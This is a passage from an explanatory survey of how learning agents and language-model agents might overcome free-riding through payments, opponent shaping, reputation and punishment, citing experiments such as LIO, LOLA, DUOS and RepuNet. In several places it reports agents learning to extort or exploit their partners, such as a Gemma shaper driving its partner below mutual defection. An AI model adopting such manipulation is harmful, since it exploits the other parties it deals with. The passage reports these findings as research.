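Smaller agreements can also work if they have at least five members. With four, each contributed token returns only 0.914 tokens to the members as a group, so they would stop contributing. With five, each member gets 22.9 tokens and each of the two outsiders gets 42.9. No member wants to leave, because the contributions would then end, and neither outsider wants to join. A voluntary agreement could therefore settle at five members and leave two free-riders. If the agreement took effect only when all seven had joined, nobody could benefit by staying out,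 but someone would still have to enforce it.

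## Can agents learn to pay one another to contribute?

Agents can also pay each other for contributing. In the pool game, an agent that contributes a token loses about 0.771 tokens, and the six others gain about 1.371 between them. If the six together paid the contributor 0.9 tokens, all seven would gain.

No single agent would make that payment, because another agent's token is worth only 0.229 to it. At least four of the other six would have to share it, and each would rather be one of the two that don't pay. Suppose each of the seven agents offers every other agent 0.129 tokens for each token that agent contributes. Six such payments just cover a contributor's loss. If everyone contributes everything, the payments cancel out and each agent ends with 32 tokens. But an agent that contributes, collects the payments and makes none itself ends with about 47.4, as much as an ordinary free-rider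 among six contributors. Unless something forces the agents to honour their offers, they are tempted to withhold payments instead of contributions.

### Learning what to pay

Agents have difficulty learning by trial and error what a payment is worth. If one agent pays another to clean a river, the recipient won't clean more until its policy has changed, which may take many episodes. An ordinary learner credits an action only with benefits that arrive in the same episode, so it counts the cost of the payment but misses the later benefit.

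Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, had the payer calculate how its payments alter what the recipient learns. Their method, LIO, gives each agent an incentive function as well as a policy. The incentive function is a neural network that decides what to pay the others, and training works in four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Agent *i*'s incentive function takes in what *i* observes and what the others do, and pays each of them between zero and a fixed maximum. It can't impose fines.
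2. Each recipient *j* adds these payments to its reward from the game and adjusts its policy parameters θⱼ in the usual way, so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Agent *i* adjusts the parameters ηᵢ of its incentive function to increase its own game reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

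For the last step, the giver needs to know how its reward *J*ᵢ depends on its payments. Leaving aside the charge, the chain rule gives

∂*J*ᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θⱼ/∂ηᵢ) × (∂*J*ᵢ/∂θⱼ)

where θⱼ is the recipient's policy after its update. The first factor measures how a slightly different payment would have changed what *j* learned. The second measures how a change in *j*'s behaviour affects *i*'s reward.

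Consider a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A player becomes more likely to cooperate if the other pays it over 1 more for cooperating than for defecting. The paying player gains 2 from that cooperation, so each update raises its payment for cooperating and lowers its payment for defecting. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents therefore end up cooperating. Their proof ignores what a player loses by making the payments, but a player that gains 2 could pay a little over 1 and still come out ahead.

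In the seven-agent pool game, by contrast, a lone giver would lose by paying another agent to contribute. It would gain 0.229 from each extra token contributed, but the recipient would need 0.771 per token to make contributing worthwhile.

### Escape Room and Cleanup

Yang and colleagues also tested LIO in a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if a certain number of other agents pull a lever, which costs them 1 each. The best possible total is 9 with two agents and one lever-puller, and 8 with three agents and two lever-pullers. Groups of LIO agents came close to both totals. Ordinary learners either stayed where they were or rushed to the door, and their groups had negative total rewards. When the researchers gave ordinary learners an extra action for paying others, some groups solved the game, but the results varied widely across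 20 runs.

In Cleanup, two LIO agents earned almost as much as a single controller trained to maximise their joint reward. One agent specialised in cleaning the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Pairs of ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples. Like agents with the guilt term that Hughes and colleagues used, they earned less than the LIO agents.

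The researchers tested what the harvester was paying for by pairing it with scripted partners at several points in training. After 10,000 episodes, it paid much more to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also paid for misses, probably because the partner it trained with no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference.

These results show that agents can learn useful payments, but the games don't require them to share the cost. In Escape Room, an agent that earns 10 at the door can profitably pay all the lever-pullers by itself. In two-player Cleanup, an agent that pays the other to clean has no third player who could pay instead.

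### Gifts as ordinary actions

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simpler approach, in which giving is just another action for the agent to learn. Ten agents played a version of Harvest. They could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, or a second beam that divided a gift of 1 among the agents within range. The researchers compared three ways of funding the gifts:

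- The giver paid for each gift out of its own reward.
- Each agent had a budget of 40 per episode that it could spend only on gifts.
- Each agent earned 1 unit of gift budget for every two apples it collected.

Agents with either kind of budget overharvested from roughly episode 1,500 to episode 3,500, just like agents that couldn't give at all. Only the agents whose gifts came out of their own rewards largely avoided this.

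Generosity doesn't seem to have been the main reason. During training, agents sometimes acted at random, so they gave some rewards away by accident. They could prevent these losses by removing nearby agents with the other beam. Lupu and Precup think the agents therefore learned to aim that beam accurately before apples became scarce, and could then keep the number of harvesters down. Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint, because these agents became greedy more slowly even when the researchers disabled both beams. But under all three rules, agents eventually almost stopped giving, since each did better by accepting gifts and making none.

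Gifts are more promising when agents mainly need to trust one another. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) studied risky coordination games. Unlike in a single round of the pool game, cooperation is already an equilibrium in these games, but learners often settle on a safer, worse one. Letting agents give away part of their reward made them more likely to reach the better equilibrium.

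### A central designer

A designer outside the group can make the payments instead, so that no agent has to rely on the others to pay. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives LIO's calculation to a designer that tries to maximise the agents' total reward minus the payments. The agents can be ordinary learners. The method, MetaGrad, requires each agent's policy parameters and how they change during learning, though the designer could instead use models fitted to the agents' behaviour.

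In Escape Room, MetaGrad reached the best possible results, which were about 26 with five agents and two lever-pullers and about 40 with ten agents and five lever-pullers. The 26 is the 10 that each of three agents earns, minus the 1 that each of the other two loses and the slightly more than 1 that the designer pays each of those two. A designer that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the researchers' earlier tuning. MetaGrad also got one of two agents to clean in Cleanup, and set taxes in a simulated economy.

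*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) removed the need to know how the agents learn. Its designer uses only a record of what the agents observed, did and earned to estimate which action would be best for the group and which would be best for the agent under the current payments. If the two differ, it adjusts the payments until the action that is best for the group is also best for the agent. In the pool game, this would mean paying each contributor more than 0.771 per token.

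IQ-Flow's totals in the same two Escape Room games were 28 and 45. These are equivalent to MetaGrad's 26 and 40, because Guresti and colleagues didn't subtract the payments from IQ-Flow's totals. However, they could not reproduce MetaGrad's result with ten agents. In their version, MetaGrad did about as badly as having no payments, so the evidence that it works in larger groups is uncertain.

In two-player Cleanup, IQ-Flow's best runs matched agents trained on a shared team reward. It also avoided MetaGrad's unnecessary payments to the harvester. But performance became erratic late in training. Making the agents start learning from scratch every 1,000 episodes stabilised it, but a designer could hardly do that to agents that belong to other people. Training the payment scheme first and then freezing it gave a more practical result. New agents learned much faster under the frozen scheme than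 with a shared reward, and they also earned more.

Both designers need to know the agents' rewards, which a simulation can record. If the agents belonged to different companies, the designer might have to ask how much they lose by contributing, and an agent could exaggerate to get a larger payment. Economists who design payment schemes usually try to ensure that agents do best by reporting truthfully. Yang and colleagues set this problem aside, partly because simulated agents may have no fixed private preferences to report.

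### Influencing others without paying them

An agent can also use its own behaviour to change what others learn, for example by cooperating only with those who cooperate. Computer scientists call this opponent shaping, even when the aim is mutual benefit.

Reciprocity can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but two naive learners usually end up defecting. A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. Early in training, neither player responds reliably to what the other does, so each earns more by defecting and learns to do it more often. Once both defect, a player that tries cooperating earns less. Reciprocal cooperation is still an equilibrium, but neither learner has an incentive to move towards it.

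In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called LOLA, short for "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness". If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' policy parameters, a naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase its expected reward *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner instead tries to increase

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the other player's next learning step. That step depends on how player 1 behaves, so player 1 can favour behaviour that teaches player 2 to cooperate. When two LOLA learners played each other, they developed tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

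LOLA has several weaknesses (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, 2025). It assumes that an agent knows the other's learning rule, looks only one learning step ahead, and relies on second derivatives that are hard to estimate. Later methods such as M-FOS and SHAPER look further ahead by treating a whole series of games, with the opponent's learning in between, as one longer game. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also avoids higher derivatives.

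Another successor, Advantage Alignment, comes close to a formula for reciprocity. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than its usual behaviour would. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out, agent *i* replaces its own advantage *A*ᵢ at time *t* with

*A*ᵢ + βγ × Σⱼ (discounted sum of *i*'s past advantages) × *A*ⱼ

Here γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the effect, and the sum runs over all the other agents. The extra term encourages actions that benefit the others if the interaction has gone well for agent *i* so far, and actions that harm them if it has gone badly.

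The evidence for Advantage Alignment is mixed. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models from several families greedy. Models trained with an adapted form of Advantage Alignment cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors, even against agents trained to exploit them. But Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the original method out of a tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* because it had failed their reproduction tests.

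### Extortion and cooperation

An agent that can influence how another learns won't necessarily use that influence to achieve mutual cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of the small language model Gemma 2 2B to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In some pairs, one copy was a shaper, which updated its policy only after observing its partner learn over several games.

| Pair | First player's average payoff | Second player's average payoff |
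|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Shaper that gains most from mutual cooperation, and naive learner | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The ordinary shaper first cooperated often, which kept its partner cooperating, and then gradually defected more. Its partner earned less than it would have from mutual defection. For the last row, the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects.

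Two agents that are both capable of extortion may still end up cooperating. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that each tries to teach the other to cooperate, which gradually makes both more cooperative. Their agents could remember a whole game of 100 rounds. They played another learner half of the time and a randomly chosen fixed strategy the other half, without knowing which they faced, so they learned to work out how an opponent behaved and adapt to it within the game. This ability left them open to extortion, but when both agents had it, they learned to cooperate.

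Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the training. Agents that had met only other learners ended up defecting, and so did agents that were told whom they were playing. This is good evidence that cooperation depended on having to figure out a varied set of opponents, at least in a two-player prisoner's dilemma.

Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating its own policy. Once trained, it needs only its own payoffs and a record of play. It behaves differently towards different opponents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. Against a naive learner, DUOS cooperated in 16.4%, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9%. In replays where DUOS used its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its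 behaviour over the matches as well as on its final strategy. In the more complex Coin Game, however, DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning and didn't shape its opponent.

Shaping becomes harder in larger groups. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) extended it to groups of three to five, which did better overall than naive learners. But the methods' relative performance declined when there were many other players, and the paper suggests that shaping may not work well in very large groups.

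One reason, suggested by the pool game, is that withholding contributions is a poorly targeted punishment that also weakens as the group grows, whereas a payment can go to a particular agent. With the same multiplier, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens reduces each other agent's payoff by only about 0.46 tokens in a group of 70, a tenth of the loss in a group of seven.

### Who funds the payments?

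LIO's payments cost the giver less than they appear to. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out that they don't come out of the giver's own reward. The giver is charged only in the fourth training step, and the charge affects its incentive function but not its policy. In Cleanup, a payment of 1 cost the giver 0.0001, and in the prisoner's dilemma it cost nothing. In Escape Room, Yang and colleagues charged the full amount but let the charge change the incentive function more slowly. They found that a large charge could reduce the payments to zero before the agents had learned what effect the payments had.

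These results are therefore weak evidence that agents would pay with money they could otherwise keep. In one version of Lupu and Precup's experiment, agents did bear the full cost of giving, and they eventually almost stopped.

An outside funder may also find the payments too expensive. A designer has to pay each of the seven agents in the pool game slightly more than 15.4 tokens per round to get them all to contribute everything. That comes to about 108 tokens, but full contribution makes the group only 84 tokens richer. A designer that counts every payment as a loss, as MetaGrad does, would do better to pay nothing. The group could fund the payments itself by collecting 15.4 tokens from every agent, since contributors would get the money back, but someone would have to enforce this tax.

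If the multiplier stays at 1.6, larger groups make the problem worse. In a group of 70, a contributor loses about 0.977 per token and each of the others gains about 0.023. At least 43 of the 69 others would have to share a payment to cover that loss, compared with four of six in the original game.

Recipients might also learn to demand more. In the LIO, MetaGrad and IQ-Flow experiments, they adjusted their policies to the payments they received. A recipient that could shape its payer's learning might stop cleaning until the payment rose, much as the shapers in the prisoner's dilemma trained their partners to accept a bad deal.

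Payers can take advantage of recipients too. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary learner cooperated while the LIO agent defected. Their combined reward was about −3, compared with −2 when both players cooperate. LIO also assumes that recipients can't refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues left open how to stop agents from using payments to exploit others.

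## Can reputation stop free-riding?

Payments can target a particular agent, but somebody has to fund them, whereas refusing to help an agent requires no funding. If agents know one another's records, they can refuse help to those that never gave any, which gives even a selfish agent a reason to keep a good record. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, which means treating an agent according to how it treated others. Unlike direct reciprocity, it can work between agents that will never meet again.

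### Keeping score

The standard model comes from *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998). Two players meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up a payoff of *c* to give the recipient a larger payoff, *b*. Each player starts with an image score of 0, which rises by 1 when the player helps as a donor and falls by 1 when the player refuses. Each player also has a threshold *k* and helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*. Players with higher total payoffs leave more offspring, which inherit their threshold.

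In one simulation, 100 players had about 2.5 interactions each per generation, and the recipient of help gained ten times what the helper gave up. After 166 generations, every player helped anyone whose reputation score was 0 or higher and refused everyone else.

Cooperation of this kind can be stable only if

*q* > *c* / *b*

where *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. To see why, suppose that a record shows only a player's last decision as a donor, and that donors help anyone whose record they don't know. A player that refuses to help saves *c*. When it next needs help, the donor knows about the refusal with probability *q* and withholds *b*, so the refusal costs *qb* on average. If help is worth twice its cost, donors have to know more than half of the records. Players also need enough rounds for their records to matter. With perfect information and the same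 costs and benefits, the average has to exceed three.

In larger groups, it is harder to know other players' records. When about ten random players observed each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

People seem to use such records. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a 2016 review, describes an experiment by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski in which Swiss students could pay 2 francs to give another student 4. The students knew that the recipient could never repay them, but they could see whether the recipient had given to others, and they gave more often to those who had.

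### Punished for refusing a free-rider

Image scoring is flawed because it penalizes agents for refusing to help free-riders. Suppose that giving help costs 1 token, receiving it is worth 2, and agent C has never helped anyone. Agent B meets C and refuses to help, as a discriminating donor should. B's score falls, just as it would if B had refused a generous agent. Agent A then meets B, sees the low score and refuses too. B has saved 1 token but lost help worth 2 that A would otherwise have given, so B would have done better by helping the free-rider.

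Nowak and Sigmund recognised that discriminating donors harm their own reputations when they refuse to help. In their longer simulations, which included random mutations, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Discriminating players first displaced defectors. Once the defectors had gone, players that helped everyone did as well as discriminating players and spread by chance. Eventually there were so many of them that defectors could return and live off their help.

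The economist Robert Sugden had proposed a better rule in 1986, based on what he called standing. A donor loses good standing by refusing someone who deserves help, but not by refusing someone who doesn't. The table compares image scoring with two rules that take the recipient's reputation into account.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
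| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |

Under either of the last two rules, B keeps its good reputation after refusing C. A therefore helps B, and C gets nothing.

In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for reputation rules that sustain cooperation. They allowed two reputations, good and bad, and let the judgment of a donor depend on its action, its current reputation and the recipient's reputation. That makes eight possible cases and 256 ways of judging them. A donor can also respond to its own reputation and the recipient's in 16 ways, so there are 4,096 combinations. Only eight of them, now known as the leading eight, kept cooperation high and resisted every other way of acting, even when players made occasional mistakes.

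The leading eight agree on five of the eight cases. A donor that helps a good recipient becomes good, even if it was bad before, so players can recover from a mistake. A donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good. The rules differ only in how they judge donors that help bad recipients and bad donors that refuse bad recipients. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since worked out all the stable rules, including the leading eight, for a wider range of errors. Their analysis, like Ohtsuki and Iwasa's, assumes that everyone agrees on each player's reputation.

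### From helping one agent to funding a pool

In the pool game, the six contributors can't refuse a free-rider its share of the pool without giving up their own, but they can refuse to help it with something else. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, modelled groups that first carry out a joint project and then help one another individually. In each later period, one random member needs help, and every other member can give it a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to themselves. Players called Shunners contribute to the project and help members in good standing, but never help anyone who failed to contribute.

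Free-riders can't invade a population of Shunners if

((*n* − 1) / *n*) × ((1 − *e*) / (1 − *w*)) × (*b* − *c*) × (1 − *we*) > *C*

where *C* is the net cost of contributing to the project, *w* is the probability of another period of mutual help, and *e* is the probability that a player fails to help by accident. The left side is roughly what a member gains from mutual help over the life of the group.

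Each of the seven agents gives up 15.4 tokens in a single round of the pool game. If help costs 1 token and is worth 2, they must expect more than 18 periods of mutual help to make up for that when nobody makes mistakes, and about 20 when 5% of attempts to help fail.

Punishment usually invites second-order free-riding, in which members contribute to the common good but leave the punishing to others. Here, a Shunner saves *c* each time it refuses to help someone, and it keeps its good standing. Members who help everybody lose *c* more often and gain nothing from the extra help.

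The threat of losing help can make members contribute even to a useless or harmful project, as long as they would lose less by contributing than by being excluded. The threat can also support a useful project. In a 2002 laboratory experiment, Milinski and colleagues found that people kept contributing to a shared pool when others could later refuse them help.

Agents can also act on reputations by choosing their partners. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) let players donate to anyone in their group or to nobody, instead of assigning each donor a recipient. Cooperation was almost at its maximum, while random pairing with the same image scores produced the familiar cycles. In the three-agent example, B could pass over C and help A, which would raise B's score.

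If the members of a pool can choose who belongs to it, they have a selfish reason to expel a free-rider. With the multiplier still at 1.6, the six contributors would each get 32 tokens without the seventh agent, compared with 27.4 if it stays. The free-rider's income would fall from 47.4 tokens to 20. But expulsion requires a way to keep outsiders from benefiting from the pool, which isn't feasible for a true public good.

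### Learning to use a reputation

A good rule for judging others makes cooperation possible, but agents still have to learn to rely on it. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* with ten agents that played a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. A central judge labelled each agent 0 or 1 using the stern judging rule. Each agent saw its partner's label and learned from its own payoffs whether to cooperate.

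Earlier evolutionary models had predicted 70–75% cooperation when the recipient gained five times what the helper gave up. At that ratio, the learning agents cooperated hardly more than they did under a rule that labelled everyone bad. Even at a ratio of ten, they reached only about 40%. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under stern judging, because an agent has no reason to earn a good label if nobody rewards good labels. The evolutionary models also assume that players copy successful strategies from others, whereas these agents learned only from their own experience.

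Anastassacos and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to fix two of the ten agents as reciprocators, which always cooperated with partners labelled 1 and defected against those labelled 0. This led the other eight to cooperate reliably. The second was to base part of each agent's reward on how its policy would do against itself. This raised cooperation to 75% at most, because some agents came to treat 0 as the good label and others 1.

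Without a central judge, the agents also had to learn to assign the labels themselves. A random third agent judged each encounter and earned nothing for judging accurately. Even with half of the population fixed as reciprocators, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%. Combining both remedies raised it to 80%. The agents then usually settled on image scoring, despite its flaw.

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, studied a group task, cleaning the river in the game Clean Up. They trained 120 agents and recruited 120 people, who all played in groups of five. In one condition, players could identify each other and see how much each had cleaned. In the other, players were largely indistinguishable.

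The agents' concern for their reputation was part of their reward:

apples collected − α × max(*c̄* − *c*, 0) − β × max(*c* − *c̄*, 0)

Here *c* is how much the agent cleaned and *c̄* is the group average. The weight α on cleaning less than average was between 2.4 and 3.0, and the weight β on cleaning more than average was between 0.16 and 0.20. The formula resembles Fehr and Schmidt's formula for guilt and envy, but it compares contributions instead of earnings.

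Both agents and people cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable. They also took turns at the river more often, instead of each looking after a separate stretch, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. Designers built a concern for reputation into the agents, so the agents' results show the effects of that concern but not that agents would acquire it themselves. The human results are better evidence that reputation itself matters, but players could also fine one another, and identifying shirkers may have helped them target their fines.

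### Reputation among language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would develop rules of this kind by themselves. Twelve copies of one model each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, donors decided how much to give a partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity. The richer half then survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This repeated for ten generations.

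A donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. This is just enough information to tell whether a refusal to give was justified.

Over five runs per model, average resources rose across generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little for Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly for GPT-4o. Claude's success depended on how generous its first generation was. In the three runs that became cooperative, the first agents gave away 50–54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed.

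Claude's strategies also became more elaborate. One from the tenth generation opened with a donation of 62%, weighted the previous donations in the chain at 76%, 19% and 5%, and gave less to anyone who had donated under 24%. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation among Claude agents increased less, and Gemini's small gains disappeared. This suggests that knowing the context of a donation helps, although agents may just have learned more from the longer record about how generous the population was. Vallinder and Hughes didn't report a version with no record, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the cooperation was due to reputation.

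Another version let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. With this option, Claude's agents ended up richer, though they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents used it in 14% and ended up poorer.

### RepuNet

The largest reported gains come from RepuNet, a reputation system that Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. They tested it on 20 GPT-4o mini agents, ten described in their prompts as self-interested and ten as altruistic.

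After each encounter, an agent writes short descriptions of its partner's reputation and its own, and scores each from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to keep a link to the partner for future interactions and whether to gossip about the partner to a third agent. The listener rates the gossip's credibility, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip the listener found unreliable. It may then revise its opinion of the agent being discussed and cut their link. The agents carry out all of these steps through language-model prompts, with no fixed formula for updating a reputation.

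Ren and colleagues used three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. The second was a voluntary energy-saving programme, in which participants give up some comfort to benefit the whole community. In the third, an investor hands money to a trustee, the money doubles, and the trustee can divide it as agreed or keep more. The table shows average cooperation rates in the last five rounds, over five runs.

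| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| With gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Without either | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Gossip added little, probably because agents learned enough from their own encounters. Removing reputations reduced cooperation far more than removing gossip did. Ren and colleagues report that cooperation fell below 20% without reputations, but their figures show this only when gossip was removed too. With gossip alone, results varied widely between runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, full RepuNet raised cooperation from 0.10 to 0.95 with Qwen3 plus and from 0.25 to 0.95 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

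The gains are too large to be chance, and they can't come from the altruistic agents alone, which made up only half the population. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. Agents with RepuNet could also drop partners they had rated poorly, and cooperators formed dense clusters that left defectors isolated. Ren and colleagues didn't test a version in which agents had reputations but couldn't choose their partners. Prompting agents to reflect on their own reputations may also have encouraged cooperation directly. Two of the three scenarios involve pairs, where a bad partner is easy to avoid. Cooperation was lowest in the energy programme, the scenario closest to a shared pool. Reputation did poorly when Tewolde and colleagues compared it with other mechanisms for getting language models to cooperate.

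### New names

A bad reputation doesn't deter an agent that can discard it. In *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem on the internet, where anyone can return under a new name. If a group treats newcomers as well as established members, a free-rider can exploit it, leave and come back as a newcomer. The group can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means treating them badly until they have built up a record.

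Suppose the pool's members can exclude agents, and an excluded agent gets 20 tokens a round instead of 32. An agent that withholds once gains 15.4 tokens. If newcomers have to wait one round before joining, the agent can withhold, rejoin under a new name and still gain 3.4 tokens overall. With a two-round wait, it loses 8.6 tokens overall, but every honest newcomer also loses 24 tokens by waiting.

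Friedman and Resnick proved that most of this loss is unavoidable. In a large population of players who meet at random, have finite lives and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers must accept poor treatment until they earn trust. An entry fee would let a group trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out those who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick also considered giving each person a single pseudonym that can't be replaced. This preserves anonymity, but someone has to ensure that nobody obtains two. The problem is worse with artificial agents, since developers can start a new copy of a program under a new name at almost no cost.

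### False reports and honest disagreements

Reputations based on gossip are only as good as the gossip. Suppose that a fraction ε of reports is wrong at random, so that some helpers look like refusers and the reverse. Helping then improves an agent's chance of a good report by only 1 − 2ε, and Nowak and Sigmund's condition becomes roughly

*q* × (1 − 2ε) > *c* / *b*

If the recipient of help gains twice what the helper loses, and everyone hears a report about everyone else, cooperation fails once a quarter of the reports are wrong. Deliberate lies could do more damage than random errors, because a free-rider can praise its accomplices or discredit the agents it has exploited.

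RepuNet's credibility ratings are meant to guard against false gossip, but Ren and colleagues didn't include agents instructed to spread it. About 90% of the gossip in the energy programme was positive, and agents that others gossiped about more often had better reputations. Positive gossip can help cooperators find one another, but it gives little warning about free-riders.

Reputation can fail even when everyone is honest. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) explains that the case for the leading eight assumes all players share the same judgments. When they rely on private information, disagreements can arise and spread. Suppose B saw C refuse to help a good agent, but A did not. When B later refuses C, A thinks B has turned away a good agent and judges B bad. If A then refuses B, those who still think well of B will judge A bad, so a single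 missed observation damages the reputations of two agents that both followed the rule.

Agents may also agree on the facts but apply different standards. Panchanathan and Boyd considered a population whose members help one another but ignore contributions to the joint project. If a few Shunners join and refuse to help non-contributors, the others consider this unjustified and refuse to help the Shunners, who lose most of the benefits of mutual help. Refusing to help non-contributors can sustain contributions once most members do it, but a small minority can't introduce the practice, even if mutual help lasts indefinitely.

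A single public record would prevent many of these disagreements, but someone has to maintain it by watching others and reporting on them. This takes effort, and the whole group benefits from an accurate record, so each agent would rather leave the work to the rest. One proposed solution is to give a bad reputation to anyone who doesn't contribute to the record. In theory this can stabilise cooperation, provided the group can observe who contributes.

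## Can punishment by other members stop free-riding?

Members of a group can also pay to reduce a free-rider's earnings. Such a fine harms only its target, whereas withholding contributions as punishment harms everyone who shares the pool. In experiments, people impose these fines even when they gain nothing from doing so, and contributions usually rise. But the fines can use up the gains from the extra contributions, and a selfish agent would rather leave the punishing to others.

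### Experiments with people

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play a pool game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens per round. Contributions to the pool were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so a contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to its giver. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each member had contributed and could then assign one another points, each of which cut the recipient's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. In some sessions the groups stayed together, and in others the researchers reshuffled them every round.

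| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment | Last round without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups contributed all their tokens. Everyone knew when the game would end, so selfish and fully rational players would have neither contributed nor punished. Students punished group members more the further their contributions fell below the others' average. In fixed groups, a student who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Students usually responded to punishment by contributing more in the next round.

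Students in reshuffled groups also punished free-riders, even though other people, not the punisher, would benefit if the free-rider reformed. The results were similar in two extra sessions where nobody met the same person twice. Fehr and Gächter think anger explains the punishment. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a free-rider from an otherwise generous group, and their median anger rating was 6 out of 7. Anger can make a threat of punishment credible because an angry person may carry it out even at a loss.

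Although contributions were higher with punishment, students earned roughly 40% less in the first round than they did without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round and finished about 20% ahead. Reshuffled groups took until the ninth round to get ahead and finished about 10% ahead, so over all ten rounds they would have earned more without punishment. Whether punishment raises total earnings therefore depends heavily on the length of the game. In 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment clearly paid off in the longer ones.

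Many later experiments use a simpler rate, where each token spent on punishment takes 3 from its target, so the group loses 4 in total. In the seven-agent pool game, 21 punishment tokens in a round, or three per member, would wipe out the 84 tokens that the group gains from full contribution. A threat that nobody has to carry out uses up no tokens, so punishment benefits a group most when the group has almost stopped using it.

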